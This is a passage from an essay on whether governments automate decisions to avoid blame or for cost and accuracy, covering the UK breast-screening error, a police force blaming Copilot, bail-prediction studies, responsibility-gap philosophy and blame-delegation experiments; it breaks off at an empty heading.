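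Parliament can question the head of an agency, and a minister can dismiss one. Anyone can read a published formula and check a payment by hand. A trained model has no head to question or dismiss, and a reader may learn little from its code. The contrast is not always so sharp, because the department that runs a model still has a head and some formulas are secret, as parts of the Australian aged-care tool were.

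An AI model could be either a better or a worse shield than an agency. A model has no officials who could contradict the minister. But if the public wants someone to face consequences, people may turn to the person who bought the model, because there is no official to resign. A complex model is also poorly suited to a politician with a hidden aim, because the buyer may not know what decisions it will produce.

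### The breast-screening claim

In May 2018 Jeremy Hunt, then Britain's health secretary, told the House of Commons that an estimated 450,000 women in England aged 68 to 71 had missed their final breast-screening invitation because of a "computer algorithm failure" dating back to 2009 (UK Parliament, *Statement*, 2018). Bartlett, in *Why politicians love to blame an algorithm*, thought Hunt was probably right, and expected "It was the algorithm" to become a common refrain.

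The Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) found that the computer systems had "broadly operated as they were designed to". Since the late 1980s the programme had invited women every three years, and most of the women in question had already received their final invitation at about 67. The confusion came from a specification written in November 2013, which required screening units to keep inviting women until they turned 71. The review considered this a mistake. Nobody changed the software to match, and the units did not consistently follow the new rule.

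When officials later treated the document as policy, many women appeared to have missed a screening. About 117,000 of the 196,000 women on the list the review examined were there for this reason. Officials had applied the rule to women due for screening as early as 2009, four years before anyone wrote it. The National Audit Office (2019) recorded that the official estimate fell from 450,000 to 174,000 and then to 122,000.

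An algorithm did have a fault, but it affected few women. The algorithm was a fixed rule, not a trained model, and it randomly assigned women to a trial of screening outside the usual ages. It decided who was old enough for the trial from the date that staff had entered for each batch of invitations. A woman born in December 1945 was 69 when her screening fell due on 1 December 2015, so she was entitled to an invitation. If staff had dated her batch January 2016, the software subtracted 70 from 2016 and treated anyone born before 1946 as eligible for the trial, whose random assignment could exclude her from screening. In 2009, the company that maintained the software had questioned the use of this date, but the government's product owner told it to carry on.

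The review estimated that around 5,000 women over nine years did not receive an invitation they should have. It mainly blamed delays at screening units and errors by staff who had to work with two complicated systems.

Public Health England, which advised Hunt, reported that it was "initially thought that there was a coding problem with the trial algorithm", and the independent review considered his decision right on the advice he had. None of this suggests that he invented a technical fault to protect himself. The case is better evidence of how easily people accept a technical explanation before anyone has checked it. The actual cause was a badly drafted document and a programme that three organisations ran with no single person in charge, and the review did not find any one person to blame.

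### A police force and a chatbot

In January 2026, Britain's West Midlands Police blamed a more modern kind of AI for an error in its intelligence. The force had supplied the intelligence to a Birmingham safety group that was considering whether to ban supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. The intelligence mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never happened. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told MPs that the force did not use AI and that one individual had made the mistake, according to The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026). He later apologised and said that the false match came from Microsoft Copilot, an assistant that runs on a large language model.

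Copilot produced a false statement, which the police gave to the people considering a ban, but it did not recommend one. Blaming Copilot explained where the match came from, but not why nobody had checked it. It also did not answer the wider accusation, reported in V2 Radio's *Police chief apologises for 'erroneous' Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence* (2026), that the force had misrepresented the threat to justify excluding the fans.

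This looks like reactive blame-shifting at most, and Guildford may only have been correcting the record. A force that had adopted Copilot to deflect blame would have had little reason to deny using it. Blaming the tool did not end the matter either. The force suspended Copilot and faced an official review, according to OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), and the police chief retired, according to a headline in FeedBagel's *UK Police Blame Microsoft Copilot AI for Fabricated Football Match*.

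### What the view predicts

Individual cases rarely reveal an official's motive, so the blame-shifting view needs predictions that researchers can test across many cases. It makes at least three:

- Governments automate more where decisions are unpopular, such as refusing benefits or detaining people.
- Officials resist disclosing how their systems work.
- Officials follow a machine's output more closely when outside scrutiny rises.

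Cost savings could explain much of the automation of unpopular decisions, because benefit checks and fines are also numerous and repetitive. A fair test of the blame-avoidance motive would compare decisions that are equally cheap to automate but attract different amounts of blame. Officials may also keep a system's workings secret for ordinary reasons, such as a vendor's contract or the fear that fraudsters will learn to avoid detection. Officials seeking to avoid blame would likely tell people that a machine was involved but say little about how it works.

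The prediction about scrutiny best separates the two explanations, since a system's running costs don't fall when journalists start asking about it. Some research casts doubt on that prediction. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites a finding that people who must justify themselves to others are less prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a tool despite available information that it is wrong. Officials may also cite a score without consistently following it. Interviews with American judges in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) suggest that some cite risk scores selectively to justify harsh decisions.

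The effect of scrutiny may depend on what officials have to answer for. Those who must explain their reasoning have a motive to check the machine's advice, while those who expect punishment only for departing from it are safer following it.

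## The rival view: governments automate for cost, accuracy and consistency

Governments can have good reasons to delegate a decision even when they expect no blame for it. They may want to make a promise believable, use expertise they lack, or get the same work done with fewer staff and fewer mistakes.

### Giving up control to keep a promise

Central banks are the standard example of credible commitment. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) argued that a government free to choose at every moment can do worse than one that has bound itself in advance. Suppose a government promises zero inflation, and unions and employers settle the year's wages believing it. The government can then reduce unemployment for a while by letting prices rise, because labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more. Unions can anticipate this, so they distrust the promise and demand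 higher wages from the start.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the result. Let *π* be inflation and *e* expected inflation, both in per cent, and let the government's loss be ½*π*² − 4(*π* − *e*). The first term is the harm from inflation, and the second is the gain from surprising people. If people expect zero inflation, the government's loss is 0 if it keeps its promise and −8 if it chooses 4 per cent, so it does better by breaking the promise. Its best choice is 4 per cent whatever people expect. People therefore expect 4 per cent, nobody is surprised, and the government ends up with a loss of 8 and no extra jobs.

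In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the banker counts the harm from inflation double, the inflation rate the banker would choose falls to 2 per cent, and the loss, as the public measures it, falls from 8 to 2. But such a banker would do too little for employment after, say, an oil shock, so Rogoff did not want one who cared only about inflation.

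Once wages are fixed, legislators would gain from lower interest rates, so they may sincerely complain about a central banker they chose for being strict. Kane's theory that Congress wants the Federal Reserve as a scapegoat predicts the same complaints, so they are not evidence for one explanation over the other.

The commitment argument fits some automated decisions. If a tax office often waives penalties for late returns, people learn to file late, and an automatic penalty makes the threat believable. The argument fits a bail score much less well, because the judge has made no promise that anyone doubts. Automation also does little to commit a department that can rewrite its software next week, unless a law sets the rule.

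### Which decisions suit experts

Alesina and Tabellini (2007), in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, asked which tasks voters should want politicians to keep. In their model, results depend on ability and effort, which outsiders cannot observe separately. Politicians want re-election, so they care about whether their results are good enough to win, while appointed experts want a reputation for competence, so every improvement helps them.

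When people are very unsure who has the ability for a task, good results reveal a lot about ability, so experts work harder to produce them. A politician's effort then matters less, because the election depends mostly on whether he or she has the talent. Appointed experts are therefore the better choice for technical tasks that depend more on ability than on effort. An earlier version of *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* made a stronger case for politicians where the public's wishes might change, or where a good policy had to compensate the people it made worse off.

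The model yields no general answer about who should decide on redistribution, but it predicts that politicians will prefer to keep that power. The indexing of American pensions fits this prediction poorly, because Congress gave up control over a popular form of redistribution. Weaver's explanation, that politicians fear blame, fits the case better.

The model's distinction between technical questions and questions of who should gain or lose also applies to software, but the part about reputation does not, because software has no career. Estimating which benefit claims contain errors is largely technical, whereas deciding how long a frail person should wait for care is not. Cost, accuracy and consistency would be enough to explain most cases if governments automated only technical tasks.

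### The accuracy argument

The best-known evidence that a machine could improve public decisions comes from bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 to predict what defendants would do if judges released them before trial. In one simulation, following the model's ranking cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime, which here mainly meant failing to appear in court. In another, it cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing as many people as before.

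The model is hard to test because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. But New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others. The researchers could therefore start with the defendants lenient judges released, use the model to choose the riskiest of them for jail, and compare the results with those of stricter judges.

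The gains depend on several assumptions. Even the most lenient judges jailed some defendants, so the researchers had to assume how those defendants would have behaved if released, though they tried a range of possibilities. They also assumed that judges were trying to prevent the outcomes the model predicted. This was reasonable in New York, where the law restricted what judges could consider, but would be less reasonable for sentencing, where judges also consider what punishment a crime deserves. Finally, the model decided every case in the simulation, which no court allowed it to do.

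The study also supports the argument from consistency. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that the New York judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the range of risk, rather than just the next most dangerous people. A model would treat two defendants with the same record alike, although it would also repeat any mistake in every similar case.

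Later work on the New York data supports a narrower claim. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) examined the 25 busiest judges and allowed for the possibility that they knew things missing from the files. It still found that at least 20 per cent of them made systematic mistakes in predicting who would fail to appear. Replacing those judges' decisions with a statistical rule produced results that were at least as good. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the benefit of replacing every judge was less clear and depended on how one weighed jail against missed court dates. New York also changed its bail law in 2019, so the 42 per cent figure is a historical estimate and not a reliable guide to the gain possible today.

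A field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a less favourable result. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, randomly chose which of 1,891 cases came to the judge with the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points score based on age and criminal history. Seeing the score and its recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Automatically following the recommendation would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, largely because it recommended cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model also did worse than the judge, though the model dated from 2024 or earlier.

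These findings are compatible, because the New York researchers built a model for local data while the Wisconsin court used a much simpler national score. Governments have mostly bought the simpler kind. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in real use for assessing criminal risk, at Pennsylvania's parole board. In the studies they cite, common pretrial tools ranked a randomly chosen defendant who misbehaved after release as riskier than one who did not between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The accuracy argument therefore supports building good systems better than it explains why courts adopted the ones they have.

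Even an accurate prediction may not lead to the right decision. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, note that a risk score estimates what happens if the judge does nothing, but doesn't measure whether intervening would help. Suppose two defendants each have a 40 per cent chance of rearrest if released without bail. Requiring bail would lower the first defendant's risk to 10 per cent and leave the second's unchanged. Both get the same score, although requiring bail makes sense only for the first.

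### When deferring is the better decision

None of these results limits what later models can do. If a system makes clearly fewer mistakes than officials, and its errors do not fall unfairly on one group, an official who overrides it on a hunch will usually harm people. Deferring to the system would then be good practice, and "I followed the recommendation" would often be a fair defence.

AI leaders argued in November 2026 about how far this reasoning should go. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some staff at the AI company Anthropic think people should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. By this argument, keeping human control after AI had proved better than humans at averting disasters would be irrational, and perhaps unethical. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing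 human control over to AI* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by its reporting.

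Amodei's distinction is hard to apply to many public decisions. A recommendation on whether to jail a defendant combines a prediction about whether they will return to court, which looks like a task, with a choice about how much risk justifies jail, which is part of governing.

### What governments say

Governments mostly give practical reasons for adopting AI. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* (2025) examined 200 government uses, from old rule-based systems to generative AI. About six in ten were meant to automate, streamline or tailor services, and nearly half to improve decisions or forecasts. These figures are only a rough guide to motives, because the sample does not represent all government AI and analysts identified the benefits. For courts, the OECD points to growing caseloads, small budgets and too few staff.

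Expected savings can be smaller than they sound. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* cites an estimate by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, that AI could automate 84 per cent of repetitive public service transactions in the United Kingdom. This would save 1,200 person-years of work a year, in a country with more than 500,000 civil servants.

US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, about half of them in use or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Common types included summarising text, finding patterns in data and running chatbots. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 "high-impact" uses, about 12 per cent of the total, in which AI output is a principal basis for the outcome. Few officials need protection from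 blame for summarising a document, so blame avoidance is an unlikely motive for much of the inventory. It is most plausible for the high-impact uses, which can affect benefits, policing or medical care.

Some governments openly cite budget cuts as a motive for automating. The Trump administration linked AI to reductions in the federal workforce through its Department of Government Efficiency, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 also promised more responsive government. Advertising AI makes sense for a minister or president who wants credit for modernising the state, but not for one who wants to avoid attention. The OECD similarly suggests that leaders may favour visible services to show the public some value.

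Governments also adopt AI out of enthusiasm and pressure to keep up. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues that too many American state leaders accept claims about AI's benefits without first asking whether they should use it. It cites a survey in which 59 per cent of state and local government employees said their agency had made an AI application available by 2024. Leaders who adopt AI for these reasons may buy a poor system without intending to use it to avoid blame.

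Fear of blame can slow adoption. In Brookings interviews, federal technologists described a risk-averse culture in which White House directives gave them "cover" to try new tools. They needed protection from blame for using AI, which is the reverse of using AI as protection. But OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* warns that failing to adopt AI is also a risk. As that opinion spreads, officials may begin to fear blame for keeping the old system.

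### Why the motives are hard to tell apart

Officials can publicly justify a decision by saying it will save money, but not by saying it will protect the minister. A department will probably announce savings whichever motive it has, so the announcement is very weak evidence of its actual motive.

A department's announcement that it is automating to save money is weak evidence against a blame motive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher begins by thinking it equally likely that the department mainly wanted savings or mainly wanted protection from blame. If 95 in 100 departments that mainly want savings announce savings, and 90 in 100 that mainly want protection do too, the announcement lowers the chance of a blame motive only from 50 to 49 per cent. An internal memo asking who will take the criticism would be much more informative. If 30 in 100 departments seeking protection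 leave such a memo, and only 5 in 100 others do, finding one raises the chance from 50 to 86 per cent. Searching the files and finding none lowers it only to 42 per cent, because most officials seeking protection would not write it down.

Departments may also have both motives. A finance ministry may want fewer staff while the minister's advisers want to distance the minister from refusals, and the same software can do both. Researchers would have to ask whether the department would have bought the system without the savings, or without the protection from blame. Better models make the motives even harder to tell apart, because an official who wants accuracy and one who wants protection from blame will both follow good advice.

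Some observations would nevertheless favour one view over the other:

| Evidence | Favours cost or accuracy | Favours blame avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Adoption follows a backlog, a hiring freeze or a better model | Adoption follows a scandal or comes just before unpopular cuts |
| Testing | The department measures errors before and after launch | The department could measure errors but avoids doing so |
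| Poor results | The department drops a system that costs more or errs more than staff | The department keeps it anyway |
| Approvals and refusals | The department automates whichever are easier | The department automates refusals and has people announce approvals |

Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems in use lacked some required information about how agencies were managing the risks. Such gaps might arise because officials did not want to know about errors, or because agencies had too few specialists. Fewer than 3 per cent of the federal government's technical job listings since 2016 mentioned AI skills.

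Comparing approvals with refusals may be more useful, because both can come from the same office and cost about the same to process. In 2018 Canada's immigration department began using machine learning to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India. The system could approve the eligibility of routine applicants, but only an officer could refuse anyone. A department trying to avoid blame would more likely have automated refusals and left approvals to officers. But Canadian law requires officials to give fair reasons for a refusal, which may explain the arrangement whether or not the department feared blame.

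## Does automation leave harm for which nobody is responsible?

A department may automate for good reasons and still refuse someone money that the law entitles them to. In a hypothetical case, a woman who cleans offices applies for help with her rent. The department uses a trained model bought from a vendor to recommend whether to approve each claim. Her pay varies from month to month, the model overestimates her yearly income, and it recommends refusal. A caseworker who has five minutes for each file agrees. An appeal tribunal reverses the decision seven months later, after she has lost her flat.

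Some philosophers think nobody may be responsible for a harm caused by automation. Others think somebody always is, and others think people would sometimes be better off if nobody were.

### Why a learning machine might leave a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the way people normally assign responsibility for machines and other manufactured things. If a candle in ordinary use burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected that. In both cases responsibility goes to whoever had control. Matthias thought that learning machines upset this arrangement:

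1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose to act differently.
2. A learning system follows rules that nobody wrote, and some systems keep changing their rules while in use.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator can therefore predict or prevent a particular mistake.
4. Often nobody can supervise the machine either, because it works too fast, has information the supervisor lacks, or replaces an expert who is not available.
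5. Blaming the maker or the operator for the mistake would therefore be unjust.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually minimise overall waiting time, but cannot predict how long a particular person will wait on a particular day.

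Matthias did not extend this argument to conventional software. When a programmer writes every instruction, the errors are the programmer's, and other people can find and correct them. If the cleaner's refusal came from a written formula that multiplied her best month by twelve, the people who wrote and approved the formula would be responsible. Many government systems, including Australia's aged-care tool, are closer to conventional software. A trained model that a department tests and then leaves unchanged falls in between. Nobody wrote its rules, but its builders can try it on thousands of old claims before using it on a new one.

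The argument also depends on what a person has to foresee. Suppose tests show that 2 per cent of the model's refusals are wrong. If the department refuses 10,000 claims a year, its manager can expect about 200 wrongful refusals, without knowing whether the cleaner's will be one. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge because a statistic does not rule out a particular error. But people who run hospitals and railways seldom know more than how often things go wrong, and the public still expects them to take precautions. Even if nobody could have prevented the error, the manager could have prevented the loss of the flat by making appeals faster or paying the rent until the tribunal ruled.

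### Many hands and the wish to punish

Responsibility can also disappear when a system doesn't use machine learning. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to computers in 1996. She described three other obstacles to accountability: people treat software bugs as inevitable, they find it easy to blame the computer, and companies sell software while disclaiming liability for it.

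In the cleaner's case, the vendor's analysts may have trained the model mostly on people with steady wages. The officials who bought it did not ask about anyone else. To clear a backlog, a manager cut the time allowed for each file, and the caseworker did not open the payslips. Each made at most a small mistake, and none deserves all the blame for the lost home.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, also argue that complex organisations can create gaps with little or no machine learning. They distinguish four gaps, all of which could appear in the cleaner's case:

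- Culpability: nobody deserves blame for the refusal, because everyone involved has a fair excuse.
- Moral accountability: the caseworker cannot make sense of the refusal or explain it to the applicant.
- Public accountability: the department cannot explain it to a tribunal or parliament, perhaps because a private company keeps the details to itself.
- Active responsibility: the people who design and run the system do not see preventing such harm as their job, or lack the ability or motivation to do it.

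The gap in public accountability is easier to observe than the gap in culpability that concerned Matthias, because an investigator can check whether anyone gave an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes private contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the welfare systems they ran for some American states.

In 2016 the legal philosopher John Danaher described a "retribution gap". People who suffer a serious harm often want someone punished, but when a machine caused the harm, there may be nobody who deserves punishment. They may then turn on a scapegoat, perhaps the nearest employee, whom the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A responsibility gap therefore does not reliably protect officials, because the public may blame them even if they do not deserve it.

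### The case that somebody is always responsible

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges those who believe in such gaps to say exactly when they occur. An engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks is responsible if it injures a bystander, even if she could not have predicted what it would do, because she should have done more to foresee and limit the danger. Someone who knows the risk is high and goes ahead, or who wants the harm to happen, is also responsible. A gap can therefore open only when everyone has taken proper care. Königs asks for an example of something careful people could do blamelessly with an autonomous machine but would deserve blame for doing with an ordinary one. He does not rule out that one exists, but thinks nobody has given one.

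By this reasoning, a department that never tested its model on people with irregular pay is responsible for the decision to refuse the cleaner. The model's unpredictability would be a reason to test it more. Brookings found gaps in American agencies' records of how they manage AI risks, which suggests that real departments may often be in this position.

Daniel Tigard, another philosopher, denies that automation leaves a gap in responsibility. He argues that if people can trace the harm to a human, that human is responsible, and if they cannot, they are wrong to demand that someone take the blame. The second half of this argument is harder to accept when the victim has lost her home. She may be wrong to want someone to blame, but she can still reasonably want an explanation and a remedy.

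Johannes Himmelreich, who also doubts that automation creates such gaps, proposed in 2019 that a gap exists only if nobody is responsible for what the machine did, but a person who had done the same thing would have been. Königs objects that the result of this test depends on which person one imagines. A caseworker who ignored the cleaner's payslips would deserve blame for refusing her, but one who studied them and made an honest mistake might not. In that case, replacing the caseworker with a machine would not remove any responsibility.

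An organisation can be responsible too. Philosophers such as Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a body able to form judgements and act on them can be responsible in its own right. The department chose the model, set the five-minute limit and designed the appeals process, so it had far more control over the cleaner's case than any one employee did. Holding the organisation responsible is probably the best answer to the problem of many hands. It will not satisfy people who want to blame someone who can feel guilt, and taxpayers would pay any fine a court imposed on the department.

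Careful use of a risky system remains the hardest case. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared it to a bridge that collapses even though its builders took every reasonable precaution, so that nobody is to blame and nobody has wronged the victims. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some such gaps in responsibility are tolerable, but they point out that engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, while people disagree about the standards for AI.

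Even where nobody is responsible for a harm, someone might volunteer to take responsibility. Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, considers whether a person could take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that they do. A minister could make this declaration to the cleaner, and the experiments by Miller and Reeves suggest that voters might approve, but it would help the cleaner little unless the minister then had to do something about the harm.

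### Replies since 2025

Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, argues that Königs cannot both accept that responsibility gaps exist and say that they need not worry anyone, because a responsibility gap, like a calamity, is bad by definition. Königs had already answered in a footnote that if the term implies something bad, he would say that no such gaps exist.

Champagne's other, stronger objection is that if a machine is truly autonomous, nothing its maker did causes its particular decisions, so it makes no sense to accuse the maker of negligence. But Champagne means robots with something like free will, which he says nobody has yet built. A model that sorts benefit claims has no such freedom. Someone would still have to decide to release even a freer machine, and Champagne suggests that companies should publicly accept the consequences before they do so.

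*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". If these words have their ordinary meaning, the first term suggests that someone is responsible but nobody can tell who, and the second suggests that the wrong person had control. Either term would describe the cleaner's case better than saying that nobody is responsible.

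### Tragic choices

Danaher (2022) later argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He defines a tragic choice as one between obligations that a person cannot reconcile, so that any decision leaves some obligation unmet. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients faces such a choice. Calculating which patient would gain more years of life may settle whom to treat, but it does not remove the sense of having failed the other.

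Danaher argues that people cope with tragic choices in three ways. They persuade themselves that the choice was not tragic, they delegate it, or they make it themselves and live with the guilt. Delegating to another person moves the distress to that person. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so that users do not have to. A machine feels no distress, so delegating to it could spare everyone. But this works only if people stop looking for a human to hold responsible, so Danaher thinks they should sometimes accept that nobody is. He limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns that people who delegate too much may lose the habit of moral judgement.

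In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt separated deciding how much of something to provide from deciding who receives it. Juries and lotteries can both make the second decision without an official having to defend it. A jury represents the community, gives no reasons and then disbands, so nobody has to state why one patient deserved a kidney machine more than another. A lottery doesn't compare the patients at all.

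Neither juries nor lotteries stay acceptable for long. People suspect that a jury's unstated standards are prejudiced, and they object when a lottery gives strong and weak claims the same chance. According to Kirkus Reviews, the book finds markets, political bodies, lotteries and custom all untenable, and concludes that societies most often cycle between methods. If that is right, the public may accept algorithms for such choices for a while and then turn against them too.

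Danaher's argument largely endorses blame avoidance. He recommends delegating painful decisions to something that cannot suffer from making them, and asks people not to blame those who delegate. He considers the objection that this is agency laundering, a concept Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham developed in 2019. One of their examples is Facebook, which denied responsibility for antisemitic advertising categories by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. Danaher replies that delegating a tragic choice is not agency laundering if nobody ought to be responsible for that choice. To prevent abuse, he wants officials to discuss openly whether a choice is tragic before they delegate it, and he suggests that social insurance funds could compensate people for unexpected harm.

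This reply applies only to choices that really are tragic, and an official who fears blame has a strong reason to describe a choice that way. The department's decision to refuse the cleaner money was not tragic. The law entitled her to it, so there was a right answer and the department got it wrong. Deciding which of two equally frail people should wait for home care is much closer to what Danaher has in mind, but one of them may have to wait only because ministers set a low budget. Danaher also thinks machines could help divide money between hospitals, which would extend his argument to the choices for which politicians most want to avoid blame.

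Danaher's preference for openness also conflicts with another part of his argument. In some tragic cases he would choose an opaque system because it does not reveal how it balances competing values. The public could then debate whether to delegate, but could not check afterwards how much weight the system gave to age or pain. A fair lottery avoids this problem because everyone knows that it gives no weight to either.

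The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci rejects the idea that delegating reduces responsibility. If a hospital's managers let a machine divide their budget, he argues, they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher answers with the example of two farmers who take a dispute over a field to an arbitrator. The farmers chose the arbitrator, but they did not choose where the boundary went. The comparison fits public benefits poorly, because both farmers agreed to the arbitration, which benefit applicants have rarely done, and because an arbitrator can usually give reasons.

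### Whether anyone has to answer

The moral question of who deserves blame is separate from the institutional question of who has to answer for an error. Accountability, as Bovens defines it, does not require guilt. If the vendor knew that its model failed for people with irregular pay and kept quiet, someone deserves blame, but the tribunal may never find out. Nobody deserves blame if everyone took proper care, but the head of the department can still explain the error to parliament, pay what the cleaner is owed and have the model corrected. An applicant would usually be better off in the second case.

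In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, Busuioc (2020) uses Bovens's definition of accountability to describe how automation can weaken each of its three phases, even when an official makes the final decision.

The first problem is a lack of information about how the system reached its decision. Engineers may be unable to tell which facts led a complex model to its result. They could tell with a simpler model, but the vendor may withhold its method as a trade secret, even from the department that bought the model.

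Without that information, officials struggle to explain a decision. They can use a second, simpler program to approximate the model's reasoning, but that program may rely on different factors from those that produced the refusal. Officials also have to explain political choices, such as how many rightful claims the department may refuse in order to stop one wrongful payment. A programmer may have made that choice without the minister seeing it. Officials must also explain how far the caseworker relied on the recommendation.

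Consequences then become less likely. An applicant who does not know why the department refused her cannot easily challenge the decision, and if few people complain, the department may not notice that the model is failing. Busuioc cites a Wisconsin case involving COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates the risk of reoffending. A judge referred to the score when sentencing a man to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Neither the judge nor the defendant knew how the company had calculated the score, but the state's Supreme Court found no breach of the defendant's right to due process.

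Busuioc's concern about complex models applies to fewer public systems than the concern about secrecy, because governments have mostly bought simple scoring systems. Complexity is also sometimes avoidable. Busuioc cites research in which models using two or three facts about a defendant predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, which uses 137.

Busuioc does not think any of this excuses the officials. Managers have a duty to buy systems whose decisions the department can explain, and to have those systems independently checked. Caseworkers who rely on a recommendation have a duty to understand broadly how the system works and where it may fail. But an official's duty to explain a decision does little for the applicant if the official is unable to explain it.

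Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, describe this as a problem of "imperfect delegation". In ideal delegation, a person gives a machine part of a task, the machine serves that person's goals, and the person understands how its output affects their own beliefs. The person then remains fully responsible. Loi and Spielkamp describe three ways in which real delegation falls short:

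- Distributed responsibility: managers decide on training, incentives and deadlines, so the person using the tool is only one of several who shape the result.
- Externally induced acceptance: someone else has built other goals into the tool, and the user has no good alternative to it.
- Acceptance through ignorance: the user would not rely on the tool in this case if they understood it better.

The caseworker might truthfully tell the cleaner that, with five minutes and no training, following the model seemed the fairest thing to do. Loi and Spielkamp would consider this answer honest but inadequate, because it does not justify the refusal. Punishing the caseworker would not justify it either.

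Loi and Spielkamp do not think the difficulty is special to AI, and much of it would arise with a paper checklist that head office imposed on its staff. A better tool would not necessarily solve it either. They imagine a company whose software follows sounder principles than the ones the government asked for. Citizens might get better decisions, but on the democratic theory they discuss, self-government includes being able to hold the government to account, whatever the results.

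People affected by a decision can often demand an explanation only from the official who made it. Loi and Spielkamp give the example of a public employee who is not promoted and can demand an explanation from the personnel department, but not from the managers who made its staff use the software. The cleaner is in much the same position. A tribunal can restore her benefit, but it would not normally ask the manager why caseworkers had only five minutes for each file, or the vendor why it had not tested the model on people with irregular pay.

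## Experiments on whether delegating to a machine reduces blame

Whether officials can avoid blame by delegating a decision depends on how other people react to the result. Researchers test this by staging or describing the same bad outcome, varying who or what made the decision, and measuring the blame or punishment that follows. Most participants are students or online volunteers rather than voters judging real officials. The "machine" may be a die, a simple program or something described in one sentence of an invented story.

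### Four players and 20 points

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put university students in Zurich into groups of four, with 20 points to divide. Each point was worth three Swiss francs. Player A, whom economists call the dictator, could choose a fair split of 5 points each or an unfair one that gave A and B 9 points each and the two C players 1 point each. The dictator could also hand the choice to B, who could not refuse it or pass it on. A and B gained equally from the unfair split, so a dictator who wanted it could hope that B would choose it without being asked.

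In some versions of the game, one C could then pay a point to take up to seven points in total from the other players. A dictator who chose the unfair split lost 4.27 points on average. If the dictator delegated and B chose the unfair split, the dictator lost 1.31 points and B lost 3.96. Delegating cut the dictator's punishment by 69 per cent, although the unfair split left each C with 1 point in both cases.

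Delegating was also the most profitable choice. B chose the unfair split 40 per cent of the time. A dictator who delegated lost an average of 1.31 points when B chose the unfair split and 0.24 when B chose the fair one. The expected payoff from delegating was therefore 0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24), or about 5.93 points, compared with 4.73 for choosing the unfair split directly and 4.80 for choosing the fair one.

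The share of dictators who delegated was 17 per cent when the Cs could not punish anyone and 56 per cent when they could. This is good evidence that some people delegate to escape punishment, although each version had only about 35 dictators. In another version, the same people played ten rounds. The Cs went on punishing mainly B, while delegation rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five.

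Bartling and Fischbacher also ran a version in which dictators could delegate only to a computerised die, which everyone knew had a 40 per cent chance of producing the unfair split. Dictators who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.64 points, while those who got it by delegating to the die lost 2.98. The die reduced punishment by 36 per cent, about half as much as delegating to a person did. It was more like a machine than the human delegate was, because it had no intentions and no points to lose. But its result did not depend on any facts, so it was more like a lottery than a risk score.

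### How much responsibility the dictator kept

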